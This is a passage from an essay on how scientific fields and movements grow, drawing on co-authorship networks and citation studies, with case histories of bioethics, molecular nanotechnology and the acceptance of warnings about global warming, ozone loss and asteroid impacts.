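In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) asked Frickel who might use the theory. Frickel suggested scientists who want to redirect their field, and who may wrongly believe that the best new ideas succeed on their own. In his view, ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances. His example was Americans who deny climate change, who organised before climate scientists did and succeeded in blocking policy. But they did not persuade the scientists, which suggests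 that organisation matters more in politics than in a discipline whose members can check the evidence.

*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, objects to calling Frickel and Gross's account a general theory. It argues that they list conditions that help a movement but hardly explain how particular institutions and networks changed particular disciplines. Their proposition about resources is also hard to test, because successful movements attract money and jobs. Frickel himself said that case studies cannot establish general patterns, and hoped for studies comparing many movements.

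### When separate groups join up

Some researchers look for consolidation in lists of co-authors. In *Scientific Discovery and Topological Transitions in Collaboration Networks* (2009), Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur mapped the collaborations in eight areas of research, including carbon nanotubes, quantum computing and cold fusion. Each author is a point, and a link connects any two who have written a paper together. Authors belong to the same *component* if a chain of links connects them. A young field consists of many small components, which merge as the field develops until one component contains most of the authors.

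The change can be sudden. Suppose twelve researchers work in four teams of three, and everyone has written a paper with both teammates. There are 12 coauthor links, and the largest component contains a quarter of the researchers. If three pairs from different teams then write papers together, connecting the teams in a row, the number of links rises only to 15, but all twelve researchers now belong to one component.

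Cold fusion never went through this change, although its researchers published hundreds of papers. This could be because the effect isn't real, because nobody had a reliable experiment that others could take up, or because stigma kept researchers from working together. A map of co-authors cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Links also tend to multiply faster than authors. The *densification law* describes this as

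links = *c* × authors^α,

where *c* is a constant. If α equals 1, the number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is greater than 1, the network becomes denser. For example, a field with 100 authors and 200 links has two links per author. If α is 1.2 and the field grows to 1,000 authors, it will have about 3,170 links, or 3.2 per author.

Research on climate change and agriculture grew in this way. *Evaluating a European knowledge hub on climate change in agriculture* reports 1,439 authors and 5,102 links in 2008–2010, and 2,515 authors and 13,298 links in 2012–2014. The share of authors in the largest component rose from 47.9 to 63.5 per cent. Comparing the first and last periods gives an α of about 1.7, but stopping one period earlier gives only about 1.4, because links increased sharply in the last period while the number of authors barely rose.

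The share of authors in the largest component is a better sign than a high α that separate groups have joined up, because a network also becomes denser when teams get larger. A paper by three authors creates at most three links, but a paper by ten can create 45.

### Who arrives first?

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used 1.5 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before a journal publishes it. They treated the site's 175 subject categories as fields and analysed only the 72 that had at least ten years of activity and a single clear peak. They then calculated each field's share of all the papers posted in a year. In 66 of the 72, this share followed the same kind of curve, rising quickly and then falling more slowly, though some fields took much longer than others.

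They then compared papers from a field's earliest stage, "creation", with papers from its latest, "late decay".

| Average | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields an author worked in over a career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers an author wrote over a career | 55 | 27 |
| How far the author was through that career | 8% | 60% |

Early papers also combined more distant subjects, and citations peaked in the stage just after creation. A new field has little existing work for newcomers to learn, which may explain why citations peaked early despite the "pivot penalty" for scientists who change subjects.

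The figures on careers are less reliable than they look. Singh and colleagues could follow only authors who had registered an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012. Anyone who wrote an early paper in the 1990s and later registered must have had a long career, most of it after that paper. The data would therefore make pioneers look young and productive even if they were ordinary researchers who happened not to quit. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is small and biased, and they do not claim to have found causes. They also studied only subjects that had their own category, which leaves out marginal topics that never became fields.

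A field's share of papers can fall because its ideas have spread. *From Division to Unity* (Bao, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared the wording of 11 million social science papers from 1990 to 2021 to trace the development of computational social science, which uses computing and large data sets to study society. Before 2000, papers in the new field were scattered among the others. The field's papers then formed a distinct cluster, clearest around 2014, and later blended back into the older disciplines as more social scientists adopted the methods.

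### Can citations reveal a consensus?

Researchers can form a field without agreeing on its central question. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to detect agreement from citations, without asking experts. If a literature is divided, its papers should form groups that mainly cite within themselves. As the researchers come to agree, these groups should become less distinct.

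The usual measure of such divisions is *modularity*, the share of links that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. With two equally active camps, the expected share is half, so modularity is 0.4 if 90 per cent of links stay within a camp and 0.1 if 60 per cent do.

Shwed and Bearman tried their method on settled claims, such as that smoking causes cancer and coffee does not. They then applied it to disputes about mobile phones and cancer, and about vaccines and autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* later described three patterns. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s followed a circle, returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat path, because scientists kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

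Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that this method counts every citation as support and a lack of citations as disagreement. Scientists also cite papers to attack them, and leave many papers uncited simply because they work on something else. For example, *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* shows that modularity in two journals covering HIV and AIDS research generally rose between 1988 and 2008, while knowledge of the disease advanced rapidly. The rise was probably due to greater specialisation rather than greater disagreement.

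The method is even less suited to marginal topics, because enthusiasts who cite one another will seem to agree and critics who think the topic is beneath them will be left out.

### How long does it take?

Snodin and Kinniment (2021), in *Investigating how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining*, studied ten fields that each aimed to develop a technology. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, seven of them in 5 to 26 years and the other in 63, with a median of 18 across all eight. The remaining two were atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, and a programme to repair the damage of ageing. Neither had become self-sustaining, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

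These times depend heavily on which events are chosen to mark the start and end of a field's early period. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment count 63 years for meat grown from cells, from around 1950, when one enthusiast took up the idea, to 2013, when a scientist presented a cultured hamburger on television. They count only five years for genetic circuits, which are networks of genes that biologists design. They chose 2000 as the end point because *Nature* published two successful demonstrations in one issue that year.

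Snodin and Kinniment also recorded 29 conditions for each field, year by year. Researchers in the successful fields had usually built early prototypes, found funders who would tolerate failure and got to know each other before the field became self-sustaining. Most of these fields did not have a prestigious advocate at that point. This limits what we can infer from Frickel and Gross's first proposition, which is about how a movement starts. Money was not enough for success, since both unsuccessful fields had received more than $1 million a year in risk-tolerant funding for at least a decade.

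This was a quick study by non-experts, who usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field and relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person judged when a field became self-sustaining and which conditions it met, so one judgement could influence the other. Snodin also warns that the two failures came from futurist circles he and Kinniment already knew. The median of 18 years is even less reliable as a guide for research on a danger, because the researchers may have no product to demonstrate or sell.

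### Bioethics

From the 1960s, American doctors faced new ethical questions. Surgeons began to transplant hearts, and machines could keep alive some patients who would previously have died. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors were the recognised authorities on medical ethics, but most did not want to spend time on these questions. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers took them up and began to call themselves bioethicists.

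The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, blames the American Medical Association for this loss of authority. From 1903 until the 1970s, it left doctors to interpret ethical standards for themselves, so courts and government commissions that needed advice had to look elsewhere. Baker supports his explanation by comparing the United States with Europe, which had the same new treatments. The Dutch medical association had kept its authority and negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, without giving bioethicists a major role.

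Foundations gave the American newcomers places to work. The Hastings Center, founded in 1969 with early support from the Rockefeller Foundation, hired researchers, held workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff helped write two of the field's most influential works, a government report on research ethics and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

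In a 1972 survey of American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools required one. Doctors had written no textbooks on the subject because there had been no demand, so teachers used the bioethicists' book, and later generations of doctors learned medical ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks they did the obvious things and were lucky to have such a large effect. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who studied the field's history, think bioethics would very likely have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser thinks, though he is unsure, that it would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists. If Baker is right, someone would have filled the gap anyway,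 and the money mainly influenced who was ready to do so.

Many doctors resented the bioethicists but could not shut them out, because judges and officials had their own reasons to consult them. The bioethicists also did not have to persuade anyone that heart transplants were possible. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology still had to show that their technology could work, and no judges or officials had similar reasons to consult them.

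### Molecular nanotechnology

*Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers by the American engineer Eric Drexler, proposed building machines that could handle individual molecules. These *assemblers* would bond atoms together a few at a time, in almost any stable arrangement. They could make nearly anything cheaply, including more assemblers.

Drexler warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could be catastrophic. If an assembler and each of its copies took 1,000 seconds to make another, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The idea that such machines might consume the living world became known as "grey goo". This danger depends on whether an assembler can copy itself at all, just as Szilard's chain reaction depended on finding an atom that releases two neutrons when it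 absorbs one.

The press took up Drexler's ideas before he or anyone else had done much technical work on them. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, appeared six years after the popular one. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that self-replicating machines were so dangerous that scientists should give up some lines of research. The US government was then preparing the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large programme mostly concerned with chemistry and materials science. Researchers who hoped for funding from it had good reason to worry that the public would associate their work with grey goo.

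Their most prominent spokesman was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled all of them would need many tiny fingers, which would not fit in the space available. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not always release them in the right place.

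Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position to react. He pointed to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells. In an exchange of letters published by *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler described a factory in which machines guided dry reactions. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together would reliably produce the right reaction. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

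Smalley's argument about fingers was a strong objection to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His question about chemistry was better, because Drexler could not point to a device that performed the crucial reactions. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build some things, but not almost anything. Chemists were therefore right not to accept Drexler's claims, but the exchange did not rule out that the idea was worth pursuing. A committee of the US National Research Council took roughly this position in 2006. It found that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and it favoured funding experiments that could show whether the idea worked.

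By then Drexler had lost the contest for support. Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that made the nanotechnology programme permanent. The programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines that replicate on their own, so nobody had to build anything capable of becoming grey goo. That removed one reason to expect an accident, but somebody might still build such a machine deliberately if it were possible.

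### Why did molecular nanotechnology fail to grow?

Muehlhauser suggests that its advocates damaged their own cause. They courted the public before they had much science to show, and they wrote dismissively about chemistry, the field they most needed to recruit from. Chemists responded with *boundary work*, the ways scientists mark some people or claims as outside science.

He sees the same pattern in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to one of its advocates, who may be biased, scientists who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels.

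However, Muehlhauser says that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain why both fields grew so slowly. He stresses that his impressions are rough and that he is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference.

Snodin and Kinniment's ten cases are too few to separate the effect of early prototypes from the effect of opposition by mainstream scientists. The two unsuccessful fields had no early prototypes and faced opposition, while all eight successful ones had prototypes and faced no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. The lack of prototypes may also have caused the opposition.

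In three successful fields, people joined after seeing something that worked. Supporters of cultured meat also sought publicity, and the televised tasting helped them, but they had a hamburger to show. The chemist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years making structures out of DNA. They had little practical use, but other scientists could examine them, and many joined him once the tools improved. In the mid-1990s, RNA vaccines seemed to be a dead end because the injections caused deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade and found a solution in 2005, and companies then became interested.

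These comparisons suggest that molecular nanotechnology failed mainly because its central claims were doubtful. American chemists could deny Drexler grants and respectability, but they could not stop every company and foreign government from trying to build a general-purpose assembler. Such a machine would be valuable, yet nobody has built one. The chemists' hostility may still have discouraged people from trying the early steps, particularly young chemists who needed the approval of senior colleagues.

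The dispute also discouraged careful study of the danger. Most chemists thought assemblers were impossible and saw no reason to ask whether assemblers would be safe. By 2007 Nordmann was criticising ethicists for taking remote nanotechnology too seriously. But both sides would have benefited from experiments on whether a machine could make the necessary bonds. A clear failure would have weakened the case for assemblers and for grey goo, while success would have given chemists a reason to take both seriously.

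## How did warnings that proved right win acceptance?

Nobody has run the experiments that might have settled the dispute over molecular assemblers. Scientists who studied global warming, ozone loss and asteroid impacts eventually got the measurements they needed, although those studying global warming waited more than sixty years. These three cases show what critics objected to, whether the objections were reasonable and what answered them. We can't use them to estimate how often such warnings prove right, because all three did.

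### Arrhenius and his critics

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall found that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb infrared radiation, the invisible heat that the Earth gives off. Sunlight passes through these gases easily, but heat has more trouble getting out, which keeps the planet warm. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius wanted to know whether a fall in carbon dioxide could have caused the ice ages. In 1896 he estimated that halving the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4–5 °C, and that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5–6 °C.

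Arrhenius made the first argument for global warming, but he did not mean it as a warning. His colleague Arvid Högbom had worked out that industry was adding carbon dioxide to the air about as fast as natural processes were, but neither man was worried. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a few degrees of warming did not sound bad in Sweden, and Arrhenius thought that carbon dioxide would take about 3,000 years to double at the rate of burning at the time.

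Most scientists soon decided Arrhenius was wrong. In 1900 Knut Ångström published an experiment in which his assistant passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. Removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through. A little carbon dioxide seemed to absorb all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour, which is far more plentiful, also appeared to block the same wavelengths. Critics later added that the oceans hold about fifty times as much carbon as the air and would absorb any surplus.

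Ångström's mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in his tube. Heat moves up through the air from layer to layer and escapes into space only from the high, thin layers. With more carbon dioxide, it escapes from a greater height, where the air is colder and gives off less heat. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives from the Sun, and warms until the two balance again. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so if the average height of escape rises by 150 metres, the surface warms by about

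0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1 °C.

That is roughly the direct effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

The objection was reasonable in 1900, when instruments could not clearly separate the wavelengths that each gas absorbs, but it became less so later. Arrhenius replied that the upper layers of the atmosphere mattered and contained little water vapour, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4 °C, but he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. Twenty years later, an authoritative handbook of meteorology still described the theory as abandoned. Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) concludes that scientists learned almost nothing of value about the subject for over half a century after 1896.

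### Callendar's coincidence

Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby, argued in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938) that carbon dioxide from human activity was already warming the Earth. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tonnes of the gas to the air in fifty years, and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was raising temperatures by 0.003 °C a year. Weather stations around the world had recorded about twice that much warming.

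Callendar also answered the ocean objection. He argued that the thin surface layer would soon fill up with carbon dioxide and that the deep water would take thousands of years to come into contact with the air. But nobody knew how fast the oceans mixed, and his critics had other valid objections. The old carbon dioxide measurements he used were unreliable, since a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep could change a reading. He had also left out the heat that rising air carries upwards, and any change in the clouds. Sir George Simpson, soon to be president of the Royal Meteorological Society, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", as Nautilus recounts.

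Simpson was closer to the truth than he usually gets credit for. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) write in *The Sky is Rising!* that human influence on the climate did not rise above natural variation until the 1970s. In *On increasing global temperatures*, Hawkins and Jones (2013) think that the early warming had several causes, including a natural fluctuation and recovery from volcanic eruptions. If that warming had been smaller, Callendar might have found nothing to explain. His data were good, however. Hawkins and Jones found that his temperatures agree remarkably well with a modern reconstruction, and Archer and Pierrehumbert found that his carbon dioxide figures compare well with measurements of old air trapped in ice.

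Callendar's critics were therefore right not to accept his claim, but they should not have concluded that the question wasn't worth studying. Callendar expected warming to help farmers in the north and delay the next ice age, so, like Arrhenius, he was not trying to raise an alarm.

### The objections fail

The military funded much of the research that answered the critics. Weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation passes through air, and their measurements showed that the bands blurred by earlier instruments were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them. The lines of carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly fell at different wavelengths. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass, who worked on weapons and studied the climate out of curiosity, used a computer to calculate how the radiation passed through each layer of the atmosphere. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would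 warm the Earth by 3–4 °C. Plass had ignored changes in clouds, so few scientists trusted his figure, but he had shown that they could not dismiss the effect with Ångström's argument.

The ocean objection lasted a little longer. The chemist Hans Suess and the oceanographer Roger Revelle tracked carbon through the air and sea using carbon-14, a radioactive form absent from coal and oil because they are so old. In 1957 they reported that surface water takes up a typical molecule of carbon dioxide within about ten years, which seemed to support the critics. But Revelle also realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much of the added gas surface water can keep. If carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10 per cent, the carbon in surface water rises by only about 1 per cent. The rest stays in the air until the deep ocean absorbs it, which takes much longer.

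Revelle's explanation was so hard to follow that most readers missed the point. Callendar wrote in 1958 that he still did not understand why the oceans were absorbing so little. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly the next year. Unlike Arrhenius, Callendar and Plass, they also assumed that emissions would keep growing exponentially, which moved the danger from some distant century to the next few decades.

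Researchers still had to show that carbon dioxide in the air was rising. A network of fifteen Scandinavian stations had measured it, but the readings differed by as much as a factor of two, and one leading expert thought the task almost hopeless. Charles David Keeling believed better instruments and cleaner air could remove the noise. Revelle and Suess hired him, and he took measurements in Antarctica and, from 1958, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. By 1960 he could report a rise, at about the rate expected if the oceans were not absorbing most of the emissions. Between 1958 and 1979, fossil fuels released about 78 billion tonnes of carbon, and the amount in the air grew by 42 billion tonnes, a little over half as much.

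*The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record* (2009) describes Keeling's campaign against measurement error and his struggle to keep the work funded. Sundquist wrote it with Keeling's son Ralph. The early money came from universities, instrument makers and the armed forces, and hardly any of it was for studying global warming, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* puts Ralph Keeling's modest budget at about $700,000 a year, and later at half that. Although the record is the most famous in climate science, its funding is not secure. In July 2025, UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* reported that the Trump administration planned to stop funding the observatory.

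### How much warming?

Keeling had shown that carbon dioxide was accumulating, but many climate experts saw no reason to worry. Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen since the 1940s, and smoke and other pollution might have been cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought the worst case was 2 °C of warming over 400 years. He was right that little was known, but smoke falls out of the air within weeks while carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so the warming was likely to exceed the cooling eventually. Temperatures began to rise again in the 1970s.

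In 1979 the White House science office asked for an independent review of the evidence that carbon dioxide would warm the climate. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues spent five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, looking for anything that could reduce the predicted warming to almost nothing, and found no such effect. The better computer models predicted 2–3.5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group's report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, widened this range to allow for errors in the models and estimated 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. It also warned that the deep ocean could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so a large change might be inevitable by the time anyone noticed it.

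Forty years later it was possible to check their estimate. The Conversation's *40 years ago, scientists predicted climate change. And hey, they were right* notes that carbon dioxide had risen by about 21 per cent since 1979 and temperatures by about 0.66 °C. Each doubling of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on temperature, so the implied warming per doubling is

0.66 ÷ log₂(1.21) = 0.66 ÷ 0.275 = 2.4 °C.

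The result is well inside the range, though the check is rough. Other greenhouse gases also contributed to the warming, which biases the result upward, and the oceans had not finished warming, which biases it downward.

During the 1980s, researchers drilling in Antarctica recovered air from the last ice age. Carbon dioxide and temperature had risen and fallen together, and the size of the changes matched the models' estimate of about 3 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. This evidence was persuasive because it did not depend on the models. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies had set up in 1988, published its first assessment, which stated with certainty that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. But the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* warned that unequivocal detection from observations was unlikely for a decade or more. Specialists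 therefore agreed in 1990 that warming was coming, but they could not clearly distinguish it from natural variation until 2001.

### Ozone

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that a group of industrial gases was damaging it. Manufacturers put these chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which then attack ozone in two steps:

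Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and forms chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine loses that oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

CFC producers objected that ozone depletion by CFCs was only a theory. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone or found chlorine monoxide in the upper atmosphere, and volcanoes also release chlorine. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. The companies had an obvious interest in asking for more proof, but the evidence did have gaps that scientists could fill. Scientists using balloons soon found CFCs at the heights where Molina and Rowland expected them to break up, and in 1976 instruments detected chlorine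 monoxide. The US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory the same year.

Governments acted on this evidence before anyone had observed ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Substitutes for the propellant were cheap, so the bans cost little. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and other products, and governments mostly did not restrict those uses.

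The case for further action then seemed to weaken, and someone who followed only the forecasts would have concluded that the alarm had been exaggerated. In 1979 an academy panel estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone. By 1982 the estimate had fallen to 5–9 per cent over a century, according to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, and it fell again in 1984.

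In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Halley station in Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. By October 1984 the layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, as Solomon recounts in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*. Shanklin (2010) says in *Reflections on the ozone hole* that Halley had not started monitoring ozone to detect long-term change. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors and scientists were still checking them.

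No model had predicted such a loss, because the models included only reactions between gases. The Antarctic winter is cold enough for thin clouds to form in the ozone layer. Chlorine held in harmless compounds reacts on the surface of the cloud particles, and spring sunlight then releases it all at once. Molina and Rowland had been right about the chlorine, but neither they nor anyone else had foreseen where it would do the most damage.

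International negotiations had started before the discovery. The journalist Sharmila Kuthunur notes that representatives of 28 countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, weeks before the Halley results appeared. The convention set no binding limits, but the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. That same month, a NASA aircraft flying into the hole found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. The negotiators did not have this finding, which was the strongest evidence yet that CFCs were responsible. In 1988 an international review attributed the loss to CFCs, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 to require a complete phase-out.

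Accounts differ on how much the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that delegates did not discuss the hole in the negotiations because scientists had not yet explained it. Both could be right, since the discovery alarmed the public and may have put pressure on governments even if their delegates did not discuss it.

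### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In Italy and Denmark, they had found far more iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction than in the rock above and below it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites.

They used the iridium to estimate the asteroid's size. If the clay covered the whole Earth, it contained roughly 40,000 tonnes of iridium. Iridium makes up about half a millionth of a meteorite's mass, so that amount would have come from about 80 billion tonnes of rock. If only a fifth or so of the material had spread around the world, the asteroid would have weighed nearly 400 billion tonnes and measured about 7 kilometres across. Combining this with other methods, they settled on 10 kilometres, give or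 take 4.

Many palaeontologists doubted that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Dinosaurs seemed to have declined gradually, and huge volcanic eruptions in India at about the same time might have supplied the iridium attributed to the asteroid. No known crater matched the impact, although this was weak evidence against it because the asteroid might have landed in the sea. In a 1985 editorial, the *New York Times* said astronomers should let astrologers look for the causes of earthly events in the stars. Geophysicists working for Mexico's oil company had already found a buried circular structure about 180 kilometres wide near the town of Chicxulub and described it at a conference in 1981, but few specialists in the extinction noticed. In 1991 a team of geologists identified it as the missing crater. Scientists continued to argue about how much the volcanoes had contributed to the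 extinction, but few still doubted the impact.

Still, an impact 66 million years ago does not show that another one is likely soon. Morrison and colleagues (2002) explain in *Dealing with the impact hazard* that researchers can estimate the rate of impacts from the craters on the Moon or from the number of asteroids whose orbits bring them near the Earth. These methods have different weaknesses, so their estimates are more trustworthy when they agree.

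For a long time, few people thought it worthwhile to count asteroids that might hit the Earth. SpaceDaily reports that by 1972 astronomers knew of only 13 asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's, and that Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began the first dedicated search the following year. Don Yeomans, who later ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled what researchers called the "giggle factor". According to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), people used to laugh and ask when the last impact had been.

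In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Astronomers already knew that such impacts could happen, and in 1992 NASA had recommended a systematic search for objects that might hit the Earth. They learned little from the collisions about how often the Earth is hit, but the danger became much easier to imagine. In 1998 NASA committed to finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre.

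In 2000 the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* reported that American astronomers still blamed ridicule, or the "giggle factor", for their lack of money, and that NASA was years behind schedule after spending only $2 million a year on the search. NASA reached its goal around 2011, a few years late.

### Counting the danger

Asteroids are unusual because astronomers can reduce the estimated risk just by finding them. If an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, the chance of an impact in the next century is about 1 in 5,000. If astronomers then find 90 per cent of these asteroids and calculate that none of them will hit the Earth in that time, the chance of an impact from the undiscovered tenth is about 1 in 50,000.

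Astronomers can also estimate how many large asteroids they have missed. If nine out of ten that a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is roughly 90 per cent complete. This estimate is a little high and has to be corrected, because an asteroid that was easy to find once is usually easy to find again.

Smaller asteroids are far more numerous. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, as Gizmodo recounts, and NASA missed that target by a wide margin. But the catalogue has grown quickly. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) put the total at just over 2,500 near-Earth asteroids, and The Register's *Planet killer* (2015) put it at 11,949 at the end of 2014. It passed 40,000 in 2025. Searches can still miss small asteroids. In February 2013 one roughly 20 metres across exploded without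 warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and broken glass injured more than a thousand people.

In September 2022 NASA tested a defence against asteroids by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to the Earth. NASA had hoped to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the crash shortened it by about half an hour. The method would work only if astronomers found a dangerous asteroid years in advance, because a small push needs time to move the asteroid far enough to miss the Earth.

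Soon afterwards the monitoring system had a real alert. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance had risen to 3.1 per cent by 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever given for an asteroid of that size, but within a week it had fallen close to zero.

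The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise and then fall without anyone having made a mistake. Early observations leave a wide range of possible positions for the asteroid on the day of its encounter with the Earth. If the range is a million kilometres long and includes the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, the chance of an impact is very roughly 1.3 per cent. More observations might shrink the range to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. Usually the range keeps shrinking until the Earth lies outside it. An astronomer who expects this can publish a worrying number, say what would change it and withdraw it a week later without losing credibility. That would have been much harder in 2000, when people still laughed at the subject.

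### Comparing the three cases

| | Climate change | Ozone loss | Asteroid impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First argument | 1896 | 1974 | 1980 |
| Main doubts | More carbon dioxide would absorb no more heat, and the oceans would take it up | Nobody had observed the chlorine or the damage | There was no crater and no recent disaster |
| Decisive measurement | Keeling's record from 1958, then ice cores in the 1980s | Halley's ozone record in 1985, then chlorine monoxide in 1987 | The Chicxulub crater in 1991, then the asteroid surveys |
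| Years from first argument to broad agreement | About 94 (to 1990) | About 14 (to 1988) | About 12 (to 1992) |
| Cost of early study | A few people's spare time, then a small monitoring programme | A small university project and a station already measuring ozone | About $2 million a year in the late 1990s |

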